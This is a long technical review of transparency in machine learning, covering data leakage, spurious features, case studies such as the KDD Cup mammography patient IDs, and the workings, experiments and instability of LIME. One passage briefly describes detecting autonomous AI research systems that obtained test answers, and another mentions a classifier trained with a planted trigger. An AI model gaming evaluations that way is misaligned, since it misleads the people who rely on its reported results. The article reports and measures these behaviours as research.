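# Using transparency to audit training data, repair model features and monitor decisions over time

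## Errors that test accuracy hides and what transparency can show

Machine learning builds computer programs from examples. To tell a cancerous spot on an X-ray from a harmless one, developers collect past cases with known answers and let an algorithm fit a rule, called a model, to them. Many models are too large for anyone to read because they consist of thousands or billions of numbers that mean little one by one. Transparency means access to the reasons for a model's decisions, through a readable model, an explanation, the training data or the model's internal workings. In *A Human-Centered Agenda for Intelligible Machine Learning*, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach describe many people who may want transparency, including lenders who must explain a refusal and teachers marked down by a scoring system. Operators, the people who build, deploy or maintain a model and can change or withdraw it,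 mostly want transparency to find and fix faults.

Each training example pairs features with a label. A feature is a property the model uses to make a decision. It can be an input column such as age, a word in a document, or a pattern the model has learned internally. The label is the answer someone recorded as correct. Training adjusts the model's parameters so that its answers match the labels as often as possible, but it does not distinguish features that are relevant to the task from features that merely correlate with the label.

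A model can do well on its training examples by memorising them. Developers therefore set some examples aside before training, usually at random, and measure held-out accuracy, the share of these that the trained model gets right. This is a good test for memorising because a coincidence among the training examples will probably not recur among the held-out ones.

### Why a shared flaw raises the score

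When a dataset is split at random, the training and test sets share the same quirks, so a model can score well on the test set by relying on them. Suppose that real signs of disease are enough to classify 80% of chest X-rays correctly, and that a tag in the corner of the image matches the diagnosis in 95% of them because the hospital that prints the tag takes the sicker patients. Training makes a model more likely to rely on the tag because the tag fits more labels. The test X-rays carry the same tags, so a model that uses only the tag scores 95%, and one that uses only the signs of disease scores 80%. At a new hospital where the tag is unrelated to the diagnosis and half the patients are sick, the first model's accuracy falls to 50% and the second's stays at 80%.

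Suppose a feature agrees with the label at rate *p* in the dataset and at rate *q* in use. A model that follows only this feature will have a held-out accuracy of about *p* but an accuracy of *q* in use. Collecting ten times as many examples from the same source would give a more precise estimate of *p* but would not help estimate *q*.

### The patient number that predicted cancer

The best-known real case comes from KDD Cup 2008, a data-mining contest for which Siemens released mammography data on 1,712 patients, 118 of them with cancer. Each suspect spot came with 117 numerical features whose meaning the organisers did not give. Perlich, Melville and colleagues (2008), in *Breast Cancer Identification*, report how they won. They plotted the spots against the patients' ID numbers, and the numbers fell into ranges with very different cancer rates:

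| Patient ID | Patients | With cancer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20,000 | 254 | 36% |
| 100,000 to 500,000 | 414 | 1% |
| 4,000,000 to 4,870,000 | 21 | 18 patients |
| Above 4,870,000 | 1,023 | none |

The team guessed that the organisers had pooled data from different institutions, perhaps a screening clinic and a treatment centre. The organisers later explained that they had combined data from different time periods to get more cancer cases.

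The pattern also held in the contest's test data. On the half of the patients the team had held out, adding the ID range to a simple linear model raised the average share of cancer patients found from about 83% to 88%, over the range of false alarms that counted toward the score. Another task was to list as many healthy patients as possible without including a sick one. Models without the ID typically first included a sick patient within about 200 patients, and models with it at around 1,100.

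Patient numbers would not help the model at a hospital that assigns them differently. A model that had learned to treat numbers above 4,870,000 as a sign of health could classify a sick patient as healthy because of her number. Perlich and colleagues had no such hospital to test on, so they inferred the failure on new patients and did not measure it, though the inference is persuasive.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced the explanation method LIME, cites the patient-ID problem from *Leakage in Data Mining* (Kaufman, Rosset and Perlich). Ribeiro and colleagues argue that the problem would be extremely hard to notice from predictions and raw data, and much easier with an explanation, which would list the patient ID among the reasons for a diagnosis. They seem right about the explanation, since nobody needs statistics to see that an ID number is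 a bad reason for diagnosing cancer, but their claim about raw data fits the history less well, because the contest winners found the pattern by plotting the raw data.

An explanation can also miss this problem. Perlich and colleagues suspected that deleting the ID would not remove it, so they took only the harmless spots and used the 117 other features to predict which ID range each patient belonged to. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The AUC was 0.865 for the lowest range and 0.75 for the highest. Any reasonable model could therefore infer a patient's group without the ID, perhaps because the machines were set differently. An explanation of that model's decisions would list a few unnamed measurements, none of which would look suspicious.

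An explanation also cannot settle whether a feature is legitimate, because that depends on how the data came about. In a longer account of the contest, *Medical Data Mining*, Rosset, Perlich and colleagues (2009) point out that an ID range could be fair evidence if it stood for a region where cancer is more common, but not if patients were placed in the range because they had cancer.

### What can be wrong with the data

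Data leakage occurs when the training data contains information that reveals the label but will be missing when the model is used. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) gives the example of a model that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether the patient took drugs for it. Leaks can be far less obvious. For another 2008 contest, on pneumonia caught in hospital, the organisers deleted the pneumonia codes from the records. Pneumonia patients with no other illness were left with records that listed no conditions, and every such record in the test data belonged to a pneumonia patient. Rosset and colleagues estimated that this trace alone gave an AUC of 0.84, while the runner-up's whole entry reached 0.83. Their own system reached 0.88 even without a feature written to exploit the leak, so it had probably picked up the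 trace on its own.

A spurious feature predicts the label in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the task. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts on Christianity from posts on atheism. It classified 94% of held-out posts correctly, but it relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. The two flaws overlap, and the patient ID is an example of both.

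Random label errors lower the held-out score. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) uses this effect to check AI systems that carry out research by themselves. It deliberately corrupts a share of the test labels. The highest accuracy a system can reach without seeing the test answers is then one minus that share, and a system that reports much more has probably had access to those answers. Errors that follow a pattern raise the score instead. If a clinic records every bad cough as pneumonia, a model that learns to do the same is marked correct on held-out records that contain the same error.

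Past treatment can alter outcomes before anyone records them. In the standard example, a model learned that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia, because hospitals had given asthmatic patients intensive care immediately. The labels were all correct, but it was wrong to assume that they showed what happens to a patient without that care.

Dataset shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. The difference may be in the inputs, the mix of outcomes or the relation between them. Kapoor and Narayanan cite pneumonia models that were trained on one hospital's X-rays and did not generalize to another's, because the hospitals produced their images in slightly different ways. Random splits also hide shift over time. In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth (2026) found that this inflated AUC by an average of 0.023 on 14 datasets with real timestamps,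 and by almost nothing on benchmarks where little had changed over time.

Such faults are common in published research. Kapoor and Narayanan collected reviews that found leakage in 294 papers across 17 fields. Their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had reached 648 papers in 30 fields by May 2024. Their definition of leakage is broad and includes mistakes in the test procedure, such as training on held-out examples.

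Procedural mistakes of that kind often raise test scores only slightly. In *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, Sharma (2026) ran 600 paired comparisons and found that three mistakes that let held-out labels or copies of held-out examples into training raised AUC by an average of 1.5 to 2.4 percentage points. Rescaling the columns on the full dataset made no measurable difference. Roth also found rescaling harmless across 2,047 datasets, but choosing among models by their held-out performance added an average of 4.0 percentage points. Both papers are single-author preprints, and Sharma leaves out features that stand in for the label. These averages therefore don't show how much a patient ID or a half-deleted diagnosis can add.

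### Where the reasons can come from

Some models are readable by design. A point system may be short enough to memorise, and a generalized additive model adds up a separate curve for each feature, which a person can inspect. The operator can see what the model does with a feature across all inputs, including rare ones. Microsoft's *The importance of intelligibility and transparency in machine learning* argues that most real datasets contain hidden biases and that operators need models they can edit after finding one. Wortman Vaughan and Wallach cite many tasks, some in healthcare and criminal justice, where simple models are nearly as accurate as complex ones, although lost accuracy is the usual objection to simple models. The features must also be meaningful to the operator. An additive model over the 117 unnamed mammography features would have had 117 clear curves, but the operator would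 have learned very little from them. Someone also needs subject knowledge to explain a strange curve, as with asthma and intensive care.

Some techniques explain individual decisions made by models that nobody can read. LIME and SHAP produce a feature attribution, a list of numbers showing how much each feature contributed to the decision. A counterfactual explanation gives the change in the input that would have reversed the decision, which is more useful to a refused borrower than to an operator looking for a fault. These explanations are local, meaning that they hold only for one decision and inputs close to it. An operator who reads twenty of them will most likely miss a fault that affects one patient in a thousand. Wortman Vaughan and Wallach add that an explanation may not match what the model does, and that some techniques produce different explanations for nearly identical cases.

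Training data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a decision. It is useful for finding wrong labels, which feature attribution would not reveal when the mislabelled example has ordinary features. It is less useful when a fault affects the whole dataset, as the ID ranges did, because thousands of examples each contribute a little and no single one explains the error. It also doesn't show which examples are missing from the dataset.

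Other techniques examine the model's internal features. With TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), a user supplies example images of a concept such as "striped", and the method measures how sensitive a prediction is to that concept. TCAV could test for sensitivity to a hospital tag, even though the tag is a pattern of pixels with no input column of its own. However, the user has to think of the tag first and collect examples of it.

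Written documentation can expose a fault before anyone trains a model. Wortman Vaughan and Wallach helped propose datasheets, which record why a dataset exists, what is in it, how people collected and processed it, what it is suitable for, and who distributes and maintains it. One line in a datasheet about the added cancer cases and their ID numbers would have warned every KDD Cup contestant. Perhaps the most useful entry is the time at which each value was recorded. Rosset and colleagues show that leakage disappears if every feature dates from before the decision and has not been updated since. They learned this partly from work at IBM, where they used the text of companies' websites to predict which companies would buy a product. Only the current versions of the websites were available, and some named the product because the company had already bought it.

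Kapoor and Narayanan propose a stricter document, the model info sheet, with 21 questions that require researchers to argue that their model is free of leakage. They re-examined four papers that claimed complex models beat older statistics at predicting civil war. All four had leakage, and the advantage disappeared once they corrected it. They report that info sheets would have exposed the errors and that reading the papers would not, though they made this judgement in hindsight, after examining the code. Kapoor and Narayanan also concede that a sheet cannot prevent a false claim, and that checking a claim requires an analysis others can rerun. Even an accurate document describes only what people did to the data, so it doesn't show what the model learned from it.

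### Four jobs and the evidence each needs

An operator can put these sources to four uses. A convincing explanation on a screen is not enough for any of them.

| Job | What the operator does | What would count as done |
|---|---|---|
| Audit | Finds a false assumption in the training data | The operator names the fault without a hint, and something outside the model confirms it: a count in the raw data, the people who collected it, an expert |
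| Locate | Describes the kind of input on which the model fails | New examples that fit the description show a higher error rate than other inputs |
| Repair | Stops the model relying on a feature it should not use | Accuracy rises where that feature is absent or misleading, and no substitute has taken its place |
| Monitor | Notices that decisions are getting worse in use | Alarms come early enough to act on, and seldom when nothing is wrong |

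Accuracy on held-out data from the original dataset is a poor measure of whether a repair worked. In the invented X-ray example, replacing the model that relies on the tag with the one that relies on signs of disease lowers held-out accuracy from 95% to 80% but raises accuracy in the new hospital from 50% to 80%. An operator who watched only the held-out score would undo the repair. In the mammography data, deleting the ID column would look like a repair, but the other 117 features would still carry much of the same information. Monitoring poses a different problem because the true answer may arrive months after the decision, or never, if the decision itself prevents anyone from finding out.

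## LIME: explaining single decisions to judge and clean a classifier

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) explains one decision at a time. It makes many altered copies of an input, runs the model on each copy, and estimates which parts of the input the answer depends on. It needs no access to the model's parameters or training data, so an operator can use it on any classifier they can run. Ribeiro and colleagues used it mainly for two of the operator's four jobs, audit and repair.

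### From altered copies to a short list of words

LIME first describes the input in a form that a person can read. A post becomes a list of its distinct words, each marked 1 if present and 0 if missing, even when the classifier works on numbers that a reader can't interpret. An image becomes a list of patches of similar neighbouring pixels, and a 0 means LIME has painted the patch grey.

LIME's released software, as described in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020), makes 5,000 altered copies of a post by default. For each copy, it picks at random how many words to remove and then which ones, and deletes every occurrence of those words. The classifier then gives a probability for each copy.

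A copy that has lost most of its words is poor evidence about the original, so LIME weights each copy *z* by its proximity:

π(z) = exp(−D² / σ²)

D is the distance between the copy and the original (cosine distance for text, straight-line distance for images), and the kernel width σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. An unaltered copy has a weight of 1. With the software's defaults for text, a copy of a post with half its words removed has a weight of about 0.50, and a copy with nine-tenths removed has a weight of about 0.02.

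LIME then fits a linear model *g*, which adds up one weight per word, to the classifier's probabilities *f(z)*. It looks for the weights that minimise

L = Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

where z′ is the list of ones and zeros for the copy. Errors on copies close to the original therefore cost the most.

An explanation with 300 weights would be too long to read easily, so the operator sets a maximum number of features, K. LIME chooses them with Lasso, a regression that penalises large weights and sets most weights to zero. It relaxes the penalty until K features have nonzero weights, then refits those K without the penalty. The resulting weights are the explanation. In 2016, LIME took under 3 seconds on a laptop to explain one decision of a random forest with 1,000 trees, and around 10 minutes for a large image network. The network took longer because LIME spends most of its time running the model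 it is explaining.

### A worked example with three words

Suppose a classifier gives a newsgroup post containing the words "Posting", "Host" and "God" a 0.90 probability of being about atheism (all numbers here are invented). Removing "Posting" lowers the probability to 0.40, removing "Host" lowers it to 0.80, and removing "God" raises it to 0.95.

Each word's weight is the probability with the word minus the probability without it: 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50 for "Posting", 0.10 for "Host" and −0.05 for "God". The linear model also needs a constant, which is what remains of 0.90 after subtracting the three weights, or 0.35:

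g = 0.35 + 0.50 · Posting + 0.10 · Host − 0.05 · God

This reproduces all four probabilities exactly. An operator could see that the classifier relies mostly on a word from the email header. With K = 1, the explanation would contain only "Posting".

LIME also removes words in groups. According to *g*, removing "Posting" and "Host" together should give 0.90 − 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.30. Suppose the classifier gives 0.45 instead. Removing "Host" then lowers the probability by 0.10 when "Posting" is present, but raises it by 0.05 (from 0.40 to 0.45) when "Posting" is missing. No single weight for "Host" can express both effects, so the fit is a compromise that depends on how much the fifth copy counts. In the middle row of the table, D² is the number of missing words and σ is 1, so copies with zero, one and two missing words have weights of 1, 0.37 and 0.14.

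| Copies used in the fit | Posting | Host | God | Fitted probability without "Posting" and "Host" (true value 0.45) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original and single removals only | 0.50 | 0.10 | −0.05 | 0.30 |
| All five, with proximity weights | 0.46 | 0.06 | −0.06 | 0.37 |
| All five, with equal weights | 0.43 | 0.03 | −0.09 | 0.41 |

"Posting" comes first in every row, so an operator looking for a suspicious feature would reach the same conclusion each time. The smaller weights are much less reliable. "Host" loses three-quarters of its weight between the first row and the last. The weight of "God" also changes, even though the new copy still contains it. This happens because the fitted value for the full post is now 0.86 instead of 0.90, and the change in the weight of "God" accounts for the difference.

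Ribeiro and colleagues suggest reporting how well the linear model fits the altered copies, so that readers know when to distrust it. They also note that the format can't express some reasons. For example, no list of patches can explain why a classifier labels sepia-toned photos as "retro".

### Choosing which decisions to read

An operator might have time to read ten explanations, and SP-LIME (the SP stands for submodular pick) chooses which ones. It first runs LIME on every candidate decision and puts the results in a table W, where W_ij is the size of feature j's weight in the explanation of decision i. The importance of a feature is the square root of its total weight:

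I_j = √(Σ_i W_ij)

The coverage of a set of decisions is the sum of I_j over all features that appear in at least one of their explanations. SP-LIME looks for the set of at most B decisions with the highest coverage. Finding the best set is intractable for large collections, so SP-LIME uses a greedy algorithm that starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the decision that raises coverage most. Coverage is submodular, so a decision adds less when the set already covers more of its features. This guarantees that the greedy algorithm reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage.

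Suppose there are four posts, and every word listed in their explanations has a weight of 1. "Posting" appears in three explanations, so its importance is √3 = 1.73. "Host" has √2 = 1.41, and the other words have 1.

| Post | Words in its explanation | Coverage alone | Gain once post 2 is in the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Posting, Host | 3.15 | 0 |
| 2 | Posting, Host, Re | 4.15 | |
| 3 | Posting, God | 2.73 | 1.00 |
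| 4 | Bible, church | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The algorithm picks post 2 first and post 4 second. Post 1 has the second-highest coverage on its own, but it adds no words that post 2 doesn't already cover.

SP-LIME favours features that matter in many decisions, so it is better suited to getting to know a model than to finding a rare fault. A word with a weight of 0.1 in each of 1,000 explanations has an importance of 10, while a word with a weight of 0.5 in a single explanation has an importance of 0.71 and will probably be left out. SP-LIME also has to explain every candidate before it can choose, and at 10 minutes an image, 1,000 images would have taken about a week. Using it on images also requires a way to decide when patches in two photos count as the same feature, a problem Ribeiro and colleagues left for later.

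### Tests on models with known reasons

Ribeiro and colleagues first tested whether LIME's explanations are faithful, meaning that they reflect what the model uses, on models simple enough to read. They took 2,000 book reviews and 2,000 DVD reviews and trained logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten words for any one review. On average, LIME's explanations contained over 90% of the words the model had used. A greedy method that removes the most influential word, then the next, until the prediction changes did much worse on decision trees, where removing one word often has no effect. This is a good argument for removing words in random groups.

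The measure here is recall, which does not penalise irrelevant words. If a tree used four words, a ten-word explanation could list those four and six others and still score 100%. The models were also simple enough to understand without LIME.

Theory supports LIME on some simple models. Mardaoui and Garreau prove that, with enough perturbed copies of the text, LIME gives large weights to the decisive words of simple decision trees, and that for linear models each weight roughly matches the word's contribution. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) proves a similar result for linear models on tabular data, but also finds that LIME can give misleading explanations of models that divide the inputs into regions, as decision trees do.

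In *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019) tested LIME on synthetic data with eight features. A decision tree split the inputs into six regions, and a different set of features decided the label in each region. They trained a random forest on this data and ran LIME 100 times on one point from each region. LIME mostly picked the features that separate the regions, and in three of the six regions it picked them over the features that mattered locally. This is a bad failure for a method meant to be local. The forest itself might not have learned the local rules, but in one of these regions LIME did pick the three right features when Zhang and colleagues sampled ten times closer to the point.

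In *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness*, He, Chen and colleagues (2023) planted a known reason for an image classifier's decisions by training it to respond to a small trigger pattern. They saved copies of the classifier during training. A faithful explanation should highlight the trigger more as the classifier relies on it more. In the single example they show, the correlation between highlighting and reliance was 0.607 for LIME and 0.979 for a saliency map, which needs access to the model's internals to use its gradients. They also show why it is hard to check explanations by deleting the features they name. On a program that detects vulnerable code, deleting the top 20% of words according to the saliency map lowered the score by 72%, but deleting a random 20% lowered it by 88%.

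Two of the 2016 experiments used simulated operators. In the first, Ribeiro and colleagues labelled a random quarter of the words untrustworthy, and LIME was better than the alternatives at identifying predictions that depended on them. In the second, the simulated operator chose between two random forests. The team added ten artificial words that appeared in 10% of one class and 20% of the other in the training and validation data, but in 10% of both classes in the test data. They kept pairs of forests whose validation accuracy was within 0.1% but whose test accuracy differed by at least 5%. The operator marked any artificial word in the explanations as untrustworthy and chose the forest that relied less on such words. Across 800 runs, SP-LIME did best, particularly when the operator saw few explanations. The explanations therefore contained the information needed to choose the better forest,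 but people might not recognise every bad word they see, as the simulated operator did.

### Choosing and cleaning a newsgroup classifier

The experiments with people used the atheism and Christianity posts. LIME's explanations highlighted the word "Posting", and a count of the training posts confirmed the problem. The word appears in 22% of them, and 99% of those are in the atheism class. According to an O'Reilly article about LIME, the word is also in almost 20% of the test posts, only two of which are about Christianity. A classifier that relies on the word therefore also scores well on the test set. This is a convincing audit result because the explanations identified a fault that anyone can verify in the raw data.

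To measure the harm from this fault, Ribeiro and colleagues collected 819 web pages about each subject. They used these pages to compare the original classifier with one trained on posts from which they had removed many of the misleading words by hand.

| Training data | Accuracy on newsgroup test posts | Accuracy on new web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original posts | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned posts | 88.6% | 69.0% |

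Guessing would get 50% of the web pages right, so the original classifier had learned very little about religion that applied to them. Cleaning lowered accuracy by 5.4 percentage points on the newsgroup test and raised it by 11.7 on the web pages. The cleaned classifier was still almost 20 points less accurate on the web pages than on the newsgroup test, so it probably kept some misleading words, though web pages also differ from newsgroup posts.

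Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether people could tell which of the two classifiers was better. They recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, who knew the basics of religion but were not machine-learning experts. Each worker saw six posts with both classifiers' explanations side by side, each up to six words long, and chose the classifier they expected to do better in the real world. The explanations came from either LIME or the greedy method, and the posts were chosen by either random or submodular pick, which made four versions of the task with 100 workers each. Workers did well in all four and best with SP-LIME, which combines LIME with submodular pick.

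This was easier than an operator's usual task of deciding whether a single classifier is good enough to use. The workers knew they had to choose one of two classifiers, and many irrelevant words had already been removed from one of them. No group saw only the posts and predictions, so the experiment compares ways of explaining but doesn't measure how much explanations help compared with having none. Ribeiro and colleagues do cite an earlier study whose participants missed the newsgroup problem even after looking at many mistakes.

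The next experiment asked workers to repair the worse classifier. Ten workers each saw ten posts, with up to ten words per explanation, and marked the words that the classifier should not use. The team retrained the classifier once per worker, without the words that worker had marked, which produced ten classifiers. Five new workers cleaned each of these, which produced 50, and a third round produced 250. A round took 3.6 minutes on average, so each final classifier took just under 11 minutes of cleaning.

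Accuracy on the web pages rose, and it rose more with SP-LIME than with randomly chosen posts. This is the strongest of the 2016 results because the workers, by reading explanations, improved the model's performance on new data that they never saw and didn't know existed. The three rounds removed 200 words on average with SP-LIME and 157 with random posts. At least half of the workers had chosen 174 of the 200, and all of them had chosen 68.

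The result depends on the features being words that anyone can judge, unlike the unnamed measurements in the mammography data. Even so, people can misjudge whether a word is useful or misleading. The experiment did not compare the crowd with simpler ways of cleaning, such as deleting the email headers automatically. Deleting the headers would not have been enough by itself, because Ribeiro and colleagues found that the classifier then relied on the names of people who posted often. When there is no word or column to delete, an operator has to change the training data or the training method instead.

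### Huskies, wolves and snow

In LIME's best-known experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies using 20 photos, chosen so that every wolf was in snow and no husky was. On 60 more photos, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise.

Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a graduate machine learning course saw ten photos with the classifier's answers. Eight answers were correct, and the two mistakes were on photos of a wolf without snow and a husky in snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photos with LIME's explanations and answered the questions again. Three independent evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had mentioned snow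 or the background.

| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The large increase, from 12 to 25, suggests that when a classifier relies on one visible thing, highlighting it helps people name it. Almost half of the students had already suspected snow after seeing two mistakes and eight correct answers, although they all had other guesses too.

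The drop in trust is harder to interpret. Ribeiro and colleagues tested only a classifier they had made bad on purpose, so any loss of trust counted as a success. If explanations make people more suspicious in general, perhaps because a photo cut into patches looks strange, the students would have lost trust in a good classifier too, and the experiment would not have shown it. An operator needs to know how often explanations lead people to distrust a good model, since rejecting good models also does harm.

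The same students also judged the classifier twice, and no comparison group looked at the photos again without explanations. Some students might have noticed the snow on a second look, or taken the repeated questions as a hint that something was wrong. At least one student named snow and trusted the classifier anyway, since only two failed to name snow at the end but three still trusted the classifier. Studies without such an obvious, deliberately planted flaw are a harder test.

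There is even less evidence that explanations raise trust only when they should. Ribeiro and colleagues use LIME to explain why an image network mistook an acoustic guitar for an electric one. LIME highlighted the fretboard, and they say this increases trust because the mistake is reasonable. In the O'Reilly article, a network gives a photo of a tree frog some probability of being a pool table, supposedly because the frog's eyes and hands look like billiard balls. Both stories are plausible, but people are good at finding a story for whatever LIME highlights. A simple check would have been to change the fretboard or the eyes and see whether the prediction changed.

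### Different runs, different explanations

LIME makes copies of a text with words removed at random, so two runs on the same decision use different copies and can give different explanations. *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (2020) calls explanations stable if repeated runs under the same conditions give statistically equal results. Later experiments contradict Ribeiro and colleagues, who thought LIME was "fairly robust to sampling noise" because copies far from the original get low weights.

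Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, measured how much LIME's explanations of the same decision vary, using two medical datasets. The first has 569 breast tumours with 30 features each, which a random forest classifies with around 95% accuracy. Zhou and colleagues explained one decision 100 times, using 1,000 altered copies each time and listing five features in each explanation. Only three features appeared in every explanation. In the second, a neural network predicts sepsis from 25 measurements over 24 hours, which gives LIME 600 features to choose from.

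They scored agreement between runs with the Jaccard index, which is the number of features two lists share divided by the number of distinct features across both. Two lists of five features with two in common have an index of 2/8 = 0.25. The table gives averages over 20 runs, along with results for S-LIME, their corrected version of LIME.

| Decision explained | LIME, top feature | LIME, top five | S-LIME, top five |
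|---|---|---|---|
| Breast tumour | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.85 |
| Sepsis, patient 1 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 1.00 |
| Sepsis, patient 2 | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.78 |

For the tumour, the disagreement is fairly harmless. The same two features swap first and second place, and the index for the top three is a perfect 1. For the sepsis patients, two runs agreed on the most important feature only about a third of the time. Some of this disagreement could be an artefact, because Zhou and colleagues filled gaps in the records with the last known value. A patient's temperature at 10 and 11 o'clock may be the same number, so two runs that pick different hours count as disagreeing even though they use the same value. Still, a doctor who saw only one run would not know that the next might be quite different.

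Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, blame LIME's instability on the proximity weights, which were meant to protect against noise. Their example is an image with 20 patches and the default kernel width of 0.25. By their formula, a copy with one grey patch has a weight of about 10⁻⁷, and a copy with half its patches grey has a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰. LIME greys out about half of the patches in a typical copy, and only about 2 copies in 100,000 have at most one grey patch, so nearly every copy has almost no effect on the fit. The software also adds a small penalty on large patch weights. This penalty dominates the fit and pushes all the patch weights towards zero, so their order is mostly noise. On 100 photos, the top 20 patches from different runs had a Jaccard index of around 0.4 even with over 2,000 copies, and the linear model explained almost none of the variation in the classifier's output.

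The default weights are much larger for text, and Mardaoui and Garreau argue that the penalty hardly matters for a post with a few dozen distinct words and 5,000 copies. Long documents are more of a problem because the number of copies their proof needs to guarantee a stable result grows with the ninth power of the number of distinct words. Far fewer may be enough in practice, but 5,000 will not be enough for every document.

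### Choices that change the answer

More copies only reduce random variation. The explanation also depends on settings the operator may never have looked at, and running LIME again with the same settings won't reveal this.

In LIME, the kernel width can determine whether a word counts for or against a prediction. Mardaoui and Garreau show a document in which the weight of the word "came" is negative at a width of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2. The default is 0.25, and they know of no principled way to choose the width. A narrow width also makes LIME less stable, because fewer copies of the document count.

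LIME's explanations also depend on what replaces a missing feature. If LIME paints missing image patches black, it can overlook an object that is already black, since removing the object changes little. A related problem affects tabular data, where the usual sampling ignores how features depend on each other. *Regional Explanations* (2026) still lists this among LIME's limitations. For example, LIME may run a medical model on data for a man who is 1.90 m tall and weighs 30 kg, and then base the explanation partly on the prediction for a patient who could not exist.

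Which decision is explained can matter more than any setting. Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier to separate posts on electronics from posts on cryptography, with 92% accuracy, and used LIME to explain its decisions on two posts 100 times each. For the first post, LIME consistently selected "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom", which the researchers considered relevant. For the second, it selected uninformative words. An operator would trust the classifier after reading only the first post's explanations, but not after reading only the second's.

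Even the reassuring explanation is doubtful, because two of its three "relevant" words may be the kind of header feature that LIME exposed in the atheism posts. Netcom was an internet provider, and Sternlight looks like a surname. The words did not change over 100 runs, but someone who knew the newsgroup would still have had to interpret them.

Zhang and colleagues also report a case in which LIME was stable. They trained a random forest to imitate COMPAS, a commercial program that scores the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Over 50 runs on each of two defendants, LIME consistently selected the same five features: juvenile felonies, prior offences, days in jail, race and age. They conclude that COMPAS probably uses demographic features. This conclusion seems too strong, because the imitation could use race as a proxy for data available to COMPAS but not to the imitation. LIME's explanations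 are evidence about the imitation and at most a reason to investigate COMPAS.

### Fixes and what they cost

The easiest fix is to set the random seed so that LIME makes the same copies every time. *Green LIME* (2025) notes that this removes the variation between runs. But it only hides the problem, since a different seed would still give a different explanation. A more honest fix is to run LIME several times and keep only the features that recur, which takes little time on a fast model.

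S-LIME sets the number of copies automatically. Before it adds a feature to the explanation, it tests whether the leading candidate would probably still beat the runner-up with new copies. If not, it calculates how many copies it needs and starts again. For example, if the test gives a p-value of 0.16 and the target is 0.05, it needs about 2.7 times as many. In the sepsis experiment, Zhou and colleagues allowed up to 100,000 copies for one explanation, which would be slow or expensive with a large model.

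One early variant, DLIME, avoids random copies by using training examples that resemble the input. According to *OptiLIME* (2020), this is stable but can approximate the model badly where there are few training examples, and rare cases are often the ones an operator most wants to understand. OptiLIME keeps the random copies and searches for a kernel width that balances stability against fidelity, which is how closely the linear model matches the real one.

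GLIME, Tan and colleagues' fix, makes copies that are close to the original from the start, for instance by adding a little noise to the image instead of greying out half of it. It needed only 200 to 400 copies for stable explanations and fitted the classifier better than LIME did. Ten people also rated explanations from 1 to 5. For correct predictions, they rated how well the explanation matched their intuition, giving LIME 2.96 and GLIME 3.37. For wrong predictions, they rated how much the explanation helped them understand the mistake, giving LIME 2.33 and GLIME 3.42. The second gap is substantial for such a small group, but nobody checked whether the participants understood the mistakes correctly.

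An explanation needs to be stable, but a stable explanation can still be false. A program that gave "Posting" as the explanation for every decision would be perfectly stable. Zhou and colleagues warn that a linear model with a few features may be unsuitable for a network like their sepsis predictor, however many copies it uses. They also cite research showing that developers can manipulate explanations to hide a model's bias.

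### How people use and rate LIME in 2025 and 2026

LIME is still among the most widely used explanation methods. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) counted 21,343 papers that cited it by January 2025. The paper also sorted nearly 50 variants by whether they try to make explanations more local, more faithful, easier to read, more stable or faster. Half of the variants have no public code. Many of the papers compare their variant only with the original LIME, and there is no standard test, so it is easy to find a variant that beats LIME but hard to say which is best. An operator who wants something better than the default therefore has few practical choices. One is S-LIME, which has public code and which other papers have used for comparison.

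Most new variants of LIME address the same two weaknesses, the copies and the linear model. *ABLE* (2025) trains its local model on adversarial examples, inputs with small changes that flip the classifier's answer, because the quality of a local model depends heavily on the points it learns from. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) replaces the linear model with a tree, which can express combinations such as that of "Posting" and "Host". However, a tree is harder to understand at a glance than a list of weights.

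LIME has a new use in explaining the outputs of large language models. Companies often sell access to a model without releasing its weights, which rules out methods that need gradients. A model's written reasons also often don't match how it reached its answer. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) therefore uses methods that only change the input, including LIME and a simpler one that deletes one word at a time. *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance* (2026) applies the same idea to whole parts of a prompt, which prompt writers can act on more easily.

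Removing words is a doubtful test for these models, however. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a language model may rely more on what it learned in training than on the input text. Suppose a model classifies a famous film review as negative because it learned in training that the critic hated the film. Deleting "terrible" would change nothing, so LIME would give the word almost no weight. That weight would be accurate, but the explanation would omit the real reason because it isn't in the input. Text with missing words can also make a model behave abnormally, for example by refusing to answer, and LIME would then attribute the refusal to the missing words.

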